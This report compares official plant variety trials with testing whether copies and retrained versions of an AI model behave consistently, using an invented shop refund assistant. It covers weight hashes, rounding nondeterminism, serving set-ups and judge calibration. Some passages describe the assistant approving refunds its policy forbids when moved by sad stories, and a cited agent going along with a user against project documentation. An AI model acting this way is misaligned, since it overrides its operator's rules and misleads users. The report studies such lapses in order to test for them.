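# Plant variety trials as a model for testing whether AI systems behave consistently across copies and retrained versions

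## How a plant variety trial works, and what it might check in an AI system

A plant variety trial is an official growing test of a newly bred plant. Examiners grow the new variety alongside existing ones for one or more seasons and decide whether it is distinct from the others, uniform from plant to plant, and stable when propagated. The test is usually called a DUS trial, after these three criteria. The International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV), founded by a 1961 treaty, sets the common rules. In member countries, a breeder can obtain exclusive rights over a variety only after an examination shows that it meets all three criteria.

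Developers and users of AI models have a similar problem. One trained model may run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer may replace it within months with a retrained version. A company that has tested one copy would like to know how far the result holds for the other copies and for the replacement. UPOV's rules cover only plants, and the analogy to AI is this report's own. A copied file is in some ways much easier to vouch for than a field of wheat, and in other ways harder.

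### What the law means by distinct, uniform and stable

A variety is distinct under Article 7 of UPOV's *International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants* (1991) if it is "clearly distinguishable" from every other variety commonly known when the application is filed. Article 8 requires it to be "sufficiently uniform in its relevant characteristics", allowing for the variation expected from the way it reproduces. It is stable under Article 9 if those characteristics "remain unchanged after repeated propagation" or, for a variety with a particular cycle of propagation, at the end of each cycle.

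In plant variety trials, a characteristic is a defined trait that an examiner can observe. UPOV's *General Introduction to the Examination of Distinctness, Uniformity and Stability* (2002) gives plant height, leaf shape and time of flowering as examples. The rest of the procedure depends on these traits, because the convention defines a variety by the characteristics that its genes produce. Examiners therefore study grown plants, and they would have trouble telling apart two varieties that had different genes but no visible difference.

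The definitions don't specify what counts as "clearly" or how many odd plants a "sufficiently" uniform variety can contain. The UK's *Seeds (National Lists of Varieties) Regulations 2001* allow "a very few aberrations" without giving a number. The numerical limits are in the protocols for individual crops, and they depend on the plant. Ordinary wheat, which mostly pollinates itself, has a much stricter limit than hybrid wheat.

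### One wheat variety, from application to decision

Suppose a British breeder wants to sell a new winter wheat under the current rules. The breeder gives the variety a reference, appoints a maintainer (someone who will preserve the variety and keep records of its generations) and applies online. According to the official guidance *Add a new plant variety to the Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety Lists*, applications for winter wheat close on 31 August and the seed must arrive by 15 September. A breeder who misses the date normally waits a year.

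The *Technical Protocol for Official Examination of Distinctness, Uniformity and Stability (DUS) Wheat* (2026) sets out the course of the trial. The breeder sends two kilograms of seed, free of chemical treatment, and fills in a technical questionnaire describing the variety. The test centre for wheat is Niab, the National Institute of Agricultural Botany in Cambridge. For official purposes, the submitted seed is now the variety, and Niab sows its plots from it in both years of the trial. Niab keeps the seed of successful and pending candidates in refrigerated storage as the "definitive seed" and checks any replacement the maintainer later sends against it.

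To count as distinct, a candidate must differ from every known variety. The reference collection includes all the other candidates under test, every variety with UK breeders' rights, varieties listed or protected in countries with a comparable climate, and any others that the applicant or the test centre thinks similar. Niab does not have to grow the candidate next to all of them, because it first divides the collection by a few grouping characteristics, such as ear colour or whether the ear has awns (the long bristles on some wheats). A white-eared wheat already differs from every red-eared one, so the field comparison can concentrate on varieties in the same group.

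Niab sows two plots in October or November, with about 2,000 plants in total. The ground should normally have carried no wheat for three years, so that stray plants from an older crop are not counted. In the first year, Niab also sows a plot of at least 500 plants towards the end of April. Winter wheat needs a spell of cold before it forms ears, so a true winter type sown that late stays leafy, and any plant that forms ears is easy to spot. Such a plant would not stand out in the two main plots, where every plant goes through a cold winter.

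Through the season the examiners record 26 routine characteristics. They assess some on the submitted seed, such as its colour, and most on the standing crop or on ears cut from it. They score growth habit from 1 (erect) to 9 (prostrate), and record ear emergence as the date by which half the ears have begun to show. The protocol sets in advance the smallest difference that counts, which is one or two steps on the scale for most characteristics and two days for ear emergence. The examiners also count off-types, which are plants clearly distinguishable from the rest of their variety, and for most field characteristics they accept no more than ten in 2,000. If a plant looks odd because of the way the crop was managed, they record it and leave it out of the analysis.

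The protocol normally requires at least two independent growing cycles, each a complete planting and observation. After the first, Niab assesses uniformity and picks the reference varieties most like the candidate to sow again in the second year. After the second, it pools both years' records and judges distinctness as well as uniformity. If the candidate still looks like an existing variety, the two may be grown in side-by-side plots for a third year, at the applicant's expense. Niab reports after every season, notifies the applicant of problems as they arise, and invites the breeder to inspect the plants.

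Both years' plots normally grow from the same two kilograms of seed, so the second cycle tests the same generation in different weather and a different field. Two cycles therefore show whether a difference between varieties persists under another year's conditions. They provide much less evidence about whether the variety breeds true, and the protocol accepts a variety as stable unless there is evidence against it.

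When the trial ends, Niab sends a report to the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA), the government body that administers the scheme. A positive report includes a full description of the variety. APHA then publishes a proposed decision in the monthly Seeds Gazette. Anyone who disagrees has 14 days to object and can offer evidence, and anyone affected by the final decision can appeal to an independent tribunal. If a wheat breeder applied in August 2026, the variety would reach its second harvest in the summer of 2028, and the decision would come after that.

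### Who runs the trial, and what a pass is worth

UPOV lets the plant office run the trial itself or hand it to an institute, and in some cases an office may rely on the breeder's own growing tests. *DUS protocols for testing plant varieties* lists three UK centres for agricultural and vegetable crops: Niab, the Scottish Agricultural Science Agency and the Agri-Food and Biosciences Institute in Northern Ireland. Government officials supervise them, and APHA's *DUS trials* (2024) explains that nobody can amend the procedures without a national committee's approval. For the imaginary wheat, the breeder supplies the seed and the description, while other people choose the field, score the plants and apply a limit that neither side can adjust after seeing the results. There is no such separation between developer and tester when an AI developer tests its own model using questions and a pass mark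 it chose itself.

Two legal benefits depend on the trial. One is a place on the official variety lists, which a wheat variety needs before anyone may market it in the UK. The other is the breeder's right, a form of intellectual property that lets its holder stop others from reproducing, selling, importing, exporting or stocking the variety. According to *Get plant breeders' rights for your new variety*, the right lasts 25 years for most plants in the UK and 30 for trees, vines and potatoes. The convention's minimum is 20 years, or 25 for trees and vines.

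A right of that kind has to protect something people can recognise. If nobody could tell the protected wheat from other wheat, or if half the plants grown from a bag of its seed looked like something else, a court could hardly decide whether a seller had copied it. That is a large part of why the criteria test whether a variety is one identifiable thing and whether its name will keep referring to the same thing.

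### A separate trial for merit

None of this shows that the wheat is good. Under Article 5 of the UPOV convention, a variety must be novel, distinct, uniform and stable to qualify for a breeder's right, and the only other requirements are formalities such as a name and a fee. A variety counts as novel if the breeder has not been selling it for longer than a set period before applying. An office cannot refuse the right because the wheat yields poorly or falls over in the rain. Examiners do record plant length, but only to help identify the variety.

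For agricultural crops, the UK judges merit in a second trial, of value for cultivation and use (VCU), which runs alongside the DUS trial. The result affects whether a variety can be listed, but not whether its breeder can hold rights to it, so a breeder can own a distinct wheat variety that cannot legally be marketed because it lacks merit. Under the 2001 regulations, a variety's qualities, taken as a whole, must offer "a clear improvement" over varieties already on the list, at least for production in some region. A strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. The British Society of Plant Breeders organises the trials for every crop except potatoes, normally over at least two years, according to APHA's *VCU protocols and procedures for testing agricultural crops* (2015).

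For the 2027 harvest, *Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety List Trials* (2026) lists 17 winter wheat sites for these trials, from Kent and Hampshire up to Angus, whereas the DUS trial uses plots at one centre. The controls are five established varieties, of which two are feed wheats, two are bread wheats and one is a biscuit wheat. The operators weigh the grain from each plot, estimate how much of the crop has lodged (buckled at the base to more than 45 degrees from upright), and score diseases such as mildew and yellow rust. At six of the sites, they also grow untreated plots to see how the varieties perform without fungicide. A laboratory measures the weight of a given volume of grain, and tests bread-making quality if the applicant asks.

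The merit trial depends partly on the DUS trial. The breeder submits seed for the two trials separately, so the DUS centre has to check that both samples are the same variety. It first compares the proteins of seven grains from each sample. If they don't match, it repeats the test, and if they still don't match, it grows the samples side by side. If off-types exceed 10 per cent in the DUS trial or in this check, the merit results become invalid, whatever the yield. This rule seems right, because a yield figure from a mixed or mislabelled sample may be accurate but useless for predicting how the seed a farmer buys next year will perform. An AI model's score on a safety test has the same problem if nobody has established that the copies in use behave like the copy that was tested.

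### The vocabulary needed for AI

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them.

The model builds an answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually picks one by a weighted random draw and adds it to the text. Because of this random sampling, the same copy may answer the same request differently on two occasions, even if it is working properly and has not changed.

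A business that uses a model usually adds system instructions, which is text that the software places before every conversation to give the model its job and rules. Changing this text can greatly change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. In fine-tuning, the developer changes the weights by training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Retraining means running the training again, from the beginning or from an intermediate point, often with new data or methods.

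A version is a model with one particular set of weights, so fine-tuning and retraining each produce a new version. A deployed instance is a single running copy of a version, together with the software that serves it, its settings, its system instructions and any memory it keeps of earlier conversations. Two instances with identical weights can therefore behave differently, for example if one has older system instructions.

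### The refund assistant and the two questions

The calculations use an invented example with made-up figures. An online shop uses an AI assistant to handle refund requests. The policy in the assistant's system instructions allows refunds for 30 days after delivery and forbids them after that, unless the goods were faulty. The assistant reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and approves the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a member of staff. It usually follows the policy, but when a customer writes on day 41 about shoes that aren't faulty and adds a sad story, it sometimes approves the refund anyway.

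The shop has two things to find out. First, do the copies behave alike? It may run 50 deployed instances (an invented number), some behind the website and others behind the phone app, and a customer's chance of getting a forbidden refund should not depend on which of them picks up the message. This is the counterpart of uniformity. Random sampling makes it harder to judge than a plot of wheat, though. An awned plant in an awnless variety shows what it is at a glance. When one instance approves a request that another refused, the cause may be nothing more than the luck of the draw. If every instance wrongly approves about 2 in 100 of the requests it should refuse, they are behaving alike, even though they will disagree about particular customers. An instance that approves 10 in 100 is probably a real off-type, but nobody can see that from one answer. (These rates, too, are invented.)

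The second question is whether a retrained version behaves like the last one, which corresponds to stability in a plant variety trial. The shop has grown used to one version, and perhaps written its staff procedures around how that version behaves, when the developer replaces it. Distinctness is also useful, because a shop that pays for one model may want a way to tell that it is not getting another.

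An AI assistant could behave consistently across copies and retrained versions and still be terrible. If every copy of every version approved every late refund, the assistant would be perfectly consistent, but the shop would lose money on each request. The quality of the assistant's decisions needs a separate test, just as wheat needs a separate test for yield. If customers mistook a certificate of consistency for one of quality, it could do more harm than having no certificate.

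The second question also raises a difficulty that wheat growers mostly avoid. A maintainer who multiplies seed wants the next generation to match the last, but a developer who retrains a model nearly always wants to change something about it. It is therefore unclear whether the retrained model is the same variety or a new one that needs its own trial.

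## Deciding what is being certified: copying a model and reproducing a plant

A certificate has to specify what it covers. Genes define a plant variety, so examiners try to separate inherited traits from the effects of growing conditions. A certificate for the refund assistant could cover the weights alone or the weights together with the software, instructions and memory around them. The better choice depends on how differences between copies arise.

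### How differences get into a plant variety

Two plants of one variety may differ because their genes differ or because one had better soil. According to UPOV's *Examining Uniformity* (2019), the genetic variation depends mainly on how the variety reproduces.

Growers propagate potatoes, roses and most fruit trees vegetatively, which means from tubers, cuttings or grafts. Each new plant is a piece of an old one and has the same genes, apart from the occasional mutation. A mutation sometimes affects only part of a plant, so that one shoot is green and the others are red.

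Wheat and soybeans mostly pollinate themselves. A plant has two copies of most genes, and where they differ, its offspring will vary. Self-pollination removes this variation because each generation halves, on average, the number of genes with differing copies. After five generations, only about 3 per cent of the genes that began with differing copies still have them, and a plant from that generation will have very similar descendants. Stray pollen can still bring in other genes, and UPOV may tolerate more variation in species where that happens.

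Rye and many grasses cross-pollinate. Every seed combines genes from two different plants, so examiners have no typical plant to compare an odd one with. They usually measure many plants, calculate how much the measurements vary, and check that they don't vary significantly more than in comparable varieties. For a clear-cut trait, they can still count off-types, as they do with root colour in fodder beet.

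Breeders make the simplest hybrids by crossing two inbred lines. Within each line, a plant's two copies of nearly every gene are the same, so every hybrid seed receives the same combination and the plants look alike, except for any that grow from accidental self-pollination of a parent line. Hybrids with three or four parents vary more. If breeders know how such a hybrid inherits a trait, UPOV expects the trait to appear in the predicted proportions.

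The limit on off-types depends on how a variety reproduces, even within one species. Self-pollinated wheat may have 10 off-types in 2,000 plants (0.5 per cent), but UPOV's *Guidelines for the Conduct of Tests for Distinctness, Uniformity and Stability* (2017) allow a hybrid wheat 27 in 200 (13.5 per cent). An office that applied the stricter limit to hybrids could reject a variety whose way of reproducing makes that limit impossible to meet. The limit for an AI system should likewise depend on how its operator makes the copies.

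### Hidden variation in a soybean

A self-pollinating variety can look uniform and still contain a lot of genetic variation. One example is Williams 82, the soybean from which researchers assembled the species' reference genome. Its breeders wanted to make an older variety, Williams, resistant to a root rot. They crossed Williams with a resistant soybean called Kingwa, crossed the offspring back to Williams repeatedly to recover the rest of Williams's genes, and pooled four of the resulting lines.

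Haun, Hyten and colleagues (2011), in *The Composition and Origins of Genomic Variation among Individuals*, compared two Williams 82 plants at 44,299 points in the genome. One came from seed at Iowa State University and the other from the US Department of Agriculture's collection in Illinois. The Illinois plant carried about 52.8 million DNA letters from Kingwa, and the Iowa plant about 24.9 million. The plants differed over nearly half of chromosome 3, and 25 genes appeared to be present in only one of them. The resistance gene is on that chromosome, and a long stretch of Kingwa DNA had come along with it. Different lines had kept different amounts of that DNA.

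The two plants had no obvious visible differences, so a DUS trial would probably have passed both. In these regions, the published reference genome is a patchwork of the two ancestors, and Haun and colleagues assume that no single Williams 82 plant matches it throughout.

Comparing two plants can't show how common such variation is. *Characterization of genetic heterogeneity within accessions in the USDA soybean germplasm collection* (Mihelich, Mulkey and colleagues, 2020) reports clear regions of internal genetic variation in 870 of 20,087 soybean samples, about 4 per cent. The data came from roughly three plants per sample, so the analysis could easily have missed variation that only a few plants carried. Some of this variation is useful. Haun and colleagues cite researchers who registered 18 new lines selected from within three established varieties.

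### Exact copies, and what surrounds them

AI developers have almost the opposite problem, because two copies can have identical weights and still behave differently.

A computer can copy a file of weights exactly, and anyone with access to the copy can check it with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different code, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. A test centre could record the code for the weights it tested, and the shop's engineers could run the same calculation on all 50 copies of the assistant. Matching codes would rule out any counterpart to genetic variation among the copies, so it is sensible to set the tolerance for wrong weights at zero.

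The hash only identifies the stored file, though. Some serving software compresses the weights as it loads them, so the weights in use may differ from those on the disk. A customer who buys answers over the internet never sees the file, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that the text of an answer doesn't identify the weights or the precision that produced it. *Sable* (2026) proposes a system in which a public registry holds a cryptographic commitment to the weights (a code that works much like a hash) and a digest of every other constant in the calculation. The provider then proves mathematically that an answer came from that calculation. So far the system suits only models with public weights, because using it would reveal a secret model's weights. A lighter method called TOPLOC, which *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews, hashes intermediate results instead and can detect a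 changed model, prompt or precision. Both methods need the provider's cooperation.

Even when the right weights are running, rounding can change the output. Computers store numbers to limited precision, and a common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can't represent anything between 1 and 1.0078125. If a chip adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then adds 1, the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves it at 1. The order of addition depends on the type and number of chips and on how many requests the software processes together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists driver versions and library updates as causes.

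Such tiny differences matter when two possible next words are almost equally likely. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, with random sampling switched off so that each model always chose the most likely next piece of text. In one pair of runs, "know" was more likely than "have" by almost six percentage points in the first run, but "have" was more likely by a hundredth of a point in the second, and the two answers differed from that point on. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The contest has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers change the score a lot. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation for the same model was about 1 point. With 32-bit calculation the variation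 almost disappeared, so an operator willing to pay for the extra computing can remove most of it.

The other differences are easier to understand and probably matter more to the shop. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, list many components that can affect a commercial system's answers besides the model itself:

- Settings control how the software draws each next word, and a filter may block or alter the finished answer.
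- System instructions may differ between the website and the app.
- Tools supply information from outside. If the order-lookup tool returns the dispatch date when the assistant expects the delivery date, the assistant will miscount the 30 days.
- Memory of earlier conversations may lead two instances to treat the same customer differently.

Random sampling also adds variation within each instance, and plant examiners deal with similar variation within a single plant. UPOV describes a pelargonium with white stripes on red florets, where the amount of white varies from flower to flower on the same plant. If every plant has the same mixture, the variety is uniform. In another pelargonium, some petals are not fully purple, and a plant that has such petals significantly more or less often than its neighbours may be an off-type. Examiners of the refund assistant can likewise compare how often each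 instance wrongly approves a refund.

### Four ways to make another model

**Plain copying** resembles taking a cutting but is more reliable, because a cutting can carry a mutation, while a matching hash shows that the copied file is identical to the original. A copy of a copy is also as good as the original, however long the chain. But growers can find a mutation by comparing plants, since it usually affects only one among thousands. A fault in the weights is present in every copy, so comparing copies will never reveal it. Examining 2,000 copies of the file would not help either, so the useful sample is deployed instances and their answers.

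**Compression to lower precision** stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. The nearest plant process is mutation by radiation or chemicals, which causes many heritable changes at once. Mutations are random, though, whereas compression usually follows a fixed procedure that anyone with the original weights can repeat. The compressed file has a new hash, which shows that the weights have changed but not how much the behaviour has. *DiFR* (2025) reports a method that can detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly by comparing 300 pieces of output text with what a trusted copy would produce. This shows that the wording differs, but the refund decisions may not. *Seal, Then Sample* acknowledges that a commitment to the weights of its own converted models can't certify that they behave like their parents. A compressed model should therefore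 count as a new version.

Fine-tuning is closer to essential derivation in plant law. Under UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023), an essentially derived variety keeps almost the whole genome of one initial variety but is clearly distinguishable from it. It conforms to the initial variety in its essential characteristics, except for whatever the derivation changed. Repeated backcrossing or genetic engineering can produce one, and the rules set no upper limit on the number of differences. If the initial variety is protected, its breeder's right extends to the derived one, but the derived one is still a separate variety. A fine-tuned model could have the same status, with its ancestry on record and its own trial.

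The breeders of the soybean Williams 82 wanted one resistance gene and got a large piece of a chromosome with it. Similarly, a developer who fine-tunes the refund assistant to write shorter messages might also change how it responds to sad stories. The soybean's extra DNA sits in a few stretches that geneticists can map, but fine-tuning may change numbers throughout the model, and there is no simple way to tell from those changes how its behavior will differ.

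Some evidence also suggests that descent from a common parent is a poor guide to resemblance. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied family trees among 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its child, apparently because developers keep making changes in the same direction. The comparison used published descriptions, such as licence, language and task, so it doesn't show whether the models' behaviour follows the same pattern.

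**Retraining from changed data** looks most like making a new cross, because the developer combines somewhat different ingredients and selects a result worth keeping. UPOV regards two offspring of the same cross as siblings, neither derived from the other, however similar they are. Likewise, a model retrained from scratch takes no weights from the version it replaces, though the two may share most of their data. If retraining resumes from an intermediate point, the new model does inherit weights, and the process looks more like a large fine-tuning than a new cross.

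### Whether retraining is propagation or breeding

A developer who wants to keep an existing certificate could argue that hybrid seed is also made afresh every year. The seed producer crosses the same parent lines again, and the result still counts as the same variety. UPOV lets an office assess a hybrid's stability partly by examining its parents. On this view, the training data and code are the parent lines, and each retraining is another cycle of propagation. Requiring a full trial for every update might also lead a developer to delay a useful correction in order to keep its certificate.

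However, hybrid seed stays the same because its parents stay the same, whereas a developer who retrains a model has usually changed the data on purpose. Changing the data is like replacing a parent line, and wheat examiners use the parent lines and the way the breeder combines them as evidence that one hybrid is distinct from another. Even unchanged data would not guarantee the same model, since training normally starts from random numbers and takes its examples in random order.

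Michaelov and colleagues warn that adding data from similar sources can change a model's performance abruptly. Their main example is a test of recognising prime numbers, on which results differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are old and the test covers one narrow skill, so the figure is a poor estimate for current systems. It is still good evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its product name stays the same.

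The case for treating retraining as breeding seems stronger, at least as a starting assumption. If an office does so wrongly, the developer pays for an unnecessary trial, but if it wrongly treats retraining as propagation, customers rely on a certificate for behaviour that nobody has tested.

A retrained model could still keep its name if a comparison with the previous version found no relevant change in the declared behaviours. The convention has a similar rule for plants, under which a breeder's right also covers any variety that is not clearly distinguishable from the protected one, whatever its ancestry.

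### Faults that don't come from the weights

In a plant variety trial, an odd-looking plant is an off-type only if the cause is genetic. UPOV lists many causes that don't count, including uneven light, patchy soil, disease, pests, frost, herbicide scorch and poor pollination. If examiners can't tell whether the cause is genetic, they mark the plant, perhaps photograph it, and watch how it develops. They can also observe the variety for another growing cycle, using new material or plants propagated from the odd one.

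The rule makes sense for wheat because a breeder sells seed. A farmer in Angus can learn nothing from herbicide scorch in Cambridge about the seed they will buy next year, so it would be unfair to reject a variety because of the scorch.

Suppose, though, that one of the shop's 50 instances still has last Christmas's instructions, which allowed refunds for 60 days. Its weights match their hash. When a customer asks on day 41 to return shoes that aren't faulty, the instance follows its instructions and approves the refund. An examiner who followed the plant rule would leave this instance out of the count, but the shop loses as much money as it would through a fault in the weights.

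The fault can also spread to new instances, whereas wheat seed doesn't carry scorch to a new field. Engineers often set up a new instance by copying the configuration of an old one, which would copy the outdated instructions too. Shared memory can have a similar effect. After a persuasive conversation, the assistant might store a note that managers usually approve late returns, and all 50 instances may then act on it.

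Developers can fairly object to counting such faults, because a developer that supplied sound weights shouldn't lose its certificate when a shop forgets to update a text file. The test centre can meet this objection by recording the cause separately from the count. To find the cause, engineers could restart the odd instance with the tested instructions and an empty memory, then put the same requests through it many times. If wrongful approvals fall from 10 in 100 to the usual 2 (invented figures again), the cause was in the instructions or the memory. If they stay at 10, the engineers should check the hash, then the hardware and serving software.

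A workable rule for AI would count a deployed instance as an off-type if it clearly departs from the declared behaviour and the cause lies inside the certified unit. A customer who lies about the delivery date is outside the unit, so an assistant that approves a refund because of the lie is not an off-type. If a faulty order-lookup tool causes the wrong refund, the assistant is an off-type only if the certificate includes the tool.

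### The unit to certify

| Plant variety trial | AI counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Weights | A hash can show that two sets of weights are identical |
| Individual plant | Deployed instance | One instance can give different answers to the same request |
| Growing conditions | Hardware, software, settings, instructions, tools and memory | Operators can copy these along with the weights |
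| Definitive seed in cold storage | Stored weights and their hash | Seeds in one sample may differ genetically |
| Cutting | Plain copy | Every copy has the same faults |
| Induced mutation | Compression to lower precision | Compression usually follows a repeatable procedure |
| Essentially derived variety | Fine-tuned version | Changes may run through all the weights |
| New cross, or a hybrid remade from its parents | Retrained version | The same data and code may produce a different model |
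| Off-type with a genetic cause | Instance with a fault inside the certified unit | Instructions and memory can be the cause |

A certificate for the weights alone would be simple, easy to check, and accurate for as long as the file existed. It would suit a developer that publishes weights for other people to run, much as a breeder sells seed without choosing the field. But it would guarantee little about behaviour. *DiFR* reports that some companies serving the same Kimi K2 model matched a reference version only 61 to 72 per cent on rough measures of tool use.

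For the refund assistant, and for most systems that deal with the public, the better unit is the weights plus a specified serving set-up. The specification would need to include:

- the hash of the weights, and the precision at which the software runs them;
- the serving software, and the permitted hardware and batch sizes;
- the sampling settings and any filters;
- the exact system instructions;
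- the tools, with their versions;
- the memory an instance starts with, and what it may add.

A certificate this specific could lapse whenever an engineer updates a driver. The specification can avoid much of this problem by naming a range, such as two types of chip, if the trial includes both. It should allow less variation in the instructions, because changing a single sentence can reverse a decision. A developer that publishes its weights could have them tested in one reference set-up, and each business that wanted a certificate for its own service would then need a further trial in its own set-up. If the shop later changed its assistant's instructions to extend the refund period to 45 days, the weights would still match their hash, but the certificate would not cover the assistant until someone tested it with the new instructions.

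## Choosing the behaviours and calibrating the measurement

Once the shop has specified the weights, instructions and tools to be tested, it has to decide which behaviours the examiners should look at. Wheat examiners work from an established list of characteristics, but there is no agreed list for AI models, so the examiners have to draw one up. They also have to show that the scorer, whether human or machine, would give the same answer the same score a week later.

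### Six requirements for a characteristic

UPOV sets six basic requirements for a characteristic. Its expression must:

- result from the variety's genes;
- be consistent and repeatable enough in a particular environment;
- vary enough between varieties to tell them apart;
- be capable of precise definition and recognition;
- allow a variety to be uniform;
- allow it to be stable, with the same result after repeated propagation.

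Of two candidate behaviours for the refund assistant, "approves a refund that the policy forbids" meets the requirement of precise definition and "is kind to customers" does not. A forbidden approval occurs when more than 30 days have passed since delivery, the goods aren't faulty, and the order system records an approval. Two examiners with the same log would agree on the count. For kindness, one examiner might count an apology and another might count the refund itself. A narrower behaviour, such as "acknowledges the customer's problem before giving the decision", might meet the requirement.

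In an AI system, the certified unit corresponds to a plant's genes, so the behaviour should come from something inside that unit. Forbidden approvals may fail this requirement if the certificate covers only the weights. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested coding agents on tasks where the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran in Google's software, and in six of six when it ran in another company's. With so few replies, the difference could be due to chance, but an examiner who wanted to certify the weights alone would have to rule out the software as the cause.

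Single answers vary, so the requirement of repeatability applies to the rate of forbidden approvals. UPOV's phrase "in a particular environment" matters here because the route a request takes to a model can affect the result.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares how consistently the same systems repeated their results through a programming interface and through the public chatbot page. On one reasoning test, GPT 5.4 in its thinking mode had a test–retest reliability of 95.9 per cent through the programming interface but 77.5 per cent through the chatbot. Claude Haiku showed no such drop on a general-knowledge test. A shop whose customers use a chat window should therefore run the trial through that window, or show that the choice of interface makes no difference.

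A behaviour can be precise and repeatable and still not meet the requirement for variation between models. When Parikh asked models to name a tree, 94 per cent of the answers were "oak", so the question would rarely tell two models apart. An AI certificate could reasonably drop this requirement for behaviours tested only for uniformity and stability. If every model on the market refused to reveal other customers' addresses, the shop would still want to know that all 50 of its instances refused.

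The last two requirements rule out characteristics on which even a sound variety could not pass the later tests. The exact wording of a reply fails both requirements, because sampling changes it from one answer to the next and almost any retraining would change it, but the rate of forbidden approvals can stay the same despite sampling and retraining.

UPOV doesn't require a characteristic to have commercial value, so "opens with an apology" could qualify. It also allows characteristics that are reactions to something external, such as resistance to a disease, if the method is well defined. A model's reaction to a sad story is similar. If one model received a mild complaint about tight shoes and another a moving account of a funeral, we would learn little about the models from the difference in approvals, so testers have to fix the battery's stories in advance.

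### Three types of characteristic

A qualitative characteristic has separate states that are each meaningful on their own, and growing conditions don't usually affect it. UPOV's example is the sex of a plant, and one for the refund assistant is whether it can accept a photograph of damaged goods. Few of a language model's behaviours are this clear-cut, because random sampling makes most of its choices probabilistic.

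Quantitative characteristics cover a continuous range or a count, like stem length or, for the assistant, the rate of forbidden approvals. Examiners divide the range into numbered states for the written description, but UPOV's *Trial Design and Techniques* (2022) has them compare varieties from the same trial using the original measurements. It also warns against treating all numbers alike. A rate has a true zero, so 4 per cent is twice 2 per cent. Marks from 1 to 5 for politeness only put answers in order, and the step from 1 to 2 may be bigger than the step from 4 to 5. People who evaluate AI models often average such marks, but this makes the result hard to interpret.

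A pseudo-qualitative characteristic, such as leaf shape (ovate, elliptic or circular), varies in more than one dimension, so no single scale describes it. The assistant's way of refusing also varies like this, since it may quote the policy, sympathise, suggest an exchange, or combine these. Examiners need a description and an example for every state because there are no sharp boundaries between the states.

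### Keeping the observers consistent

If different people score two varieties, a difference between the scores may come from the people rather than the varieties. UPOV therefore recommends a single observer per trial wherever possible. New observers learn from experienced ones, from manuals with pictures of the different states, and from example varieties, which are known varieties that illustrate a particular state. They then take a calibration test in which several observers score the same material. UPOV advises experienced observers to repeat the test regularly.

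For characteristics that people judge by eye, the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa. It allows for the fact that two observers will sometimes agree by chance:

κ = (P(agreement) − P(e)) / (1 − P(e))

P(agreement) is the share of cases that both observers put in the same class. P(e) is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each observer uses each class. Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. UPOV notes that people often call 0.6 to 0.8 substantial agreement and anything higher almost perfect.

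In UPOV's example, three observers score 30 plots or varieties from 1 to 6. Observers 1 and 2 agree on 11 of them, a proportion of 0.367. Chance would give 0.187, so their kappa is only 0.22. The kappa for observers 1 and 3 is 0.72. Observer 2 gave the lowest score to 15 of them and observer 1 gave it to three, which suggests that observer 2 read the scale differently and needs more training.

The same method can test a judge model, an AI model that classifies or grades another model's answers. Counting forbidden approvals doesn't need one, because the order system logs every decision. But suppose the shop also wants to know how often the assistant refuses a refund while hinting that a manager might make an exception. Somebody has to read the messages. A human examiner and a judge model each read the same 500 refusals, with these invented results:

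| | Judge finds a hint | Judge finds no hint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner finds a hint | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Examiner finds no hint | 8 | 482 | 490 |
| Total | 14 | 486 | 500 |

They agree on 488 of the 500, or 0.976. P(e) is the product of the two shares for "hint" plus the product of the two shares for "no hint", or (10/500 × 14/500) + (490/500 × 486/500) = 0.953. Kappa is then (0.976 − 0.953) / (1 − 0.953), or about 0.49. Agreement of nearly 98 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that never found a hint would agree with the examiner slightly more often, on 490 of the 500, and its kappa would be 0.

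This judge isn't ready to use. The shop could give it a clearer written definition, to serve as its calibration manual, and some stored answers with agreed classifications, to serve as its example varieties. Ten hints are also too few to learn much from, so the next calibration set should include more. Because kappa depends on how common the behaviour is, the shop should also report how many hints the judge missed. It should use the same version of the judge for both sides of any comparison, and repeat the calibration whenever the provider updates the judge.

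Human examiners need checking too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study by Messer and colleagues in which 28 graders of programming work showed almost no agreement despite sharing a marking scheme. Individual graders were also inconsistent when they re-marked work they had already graded. Two people should therefore classify the answers independently before anyone compares a judge model's classifications with theirs. If the two can't agree, the definition of the behaviour probably needs work.

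### Building a battery

A battery is a fixed set of test requests. To build one, the shop could start with situations, such as a customer who writes on day 41 about shoes that aren't faulty and mentions a bereavement. It would then write several paraphrases of each request and run each one several times.

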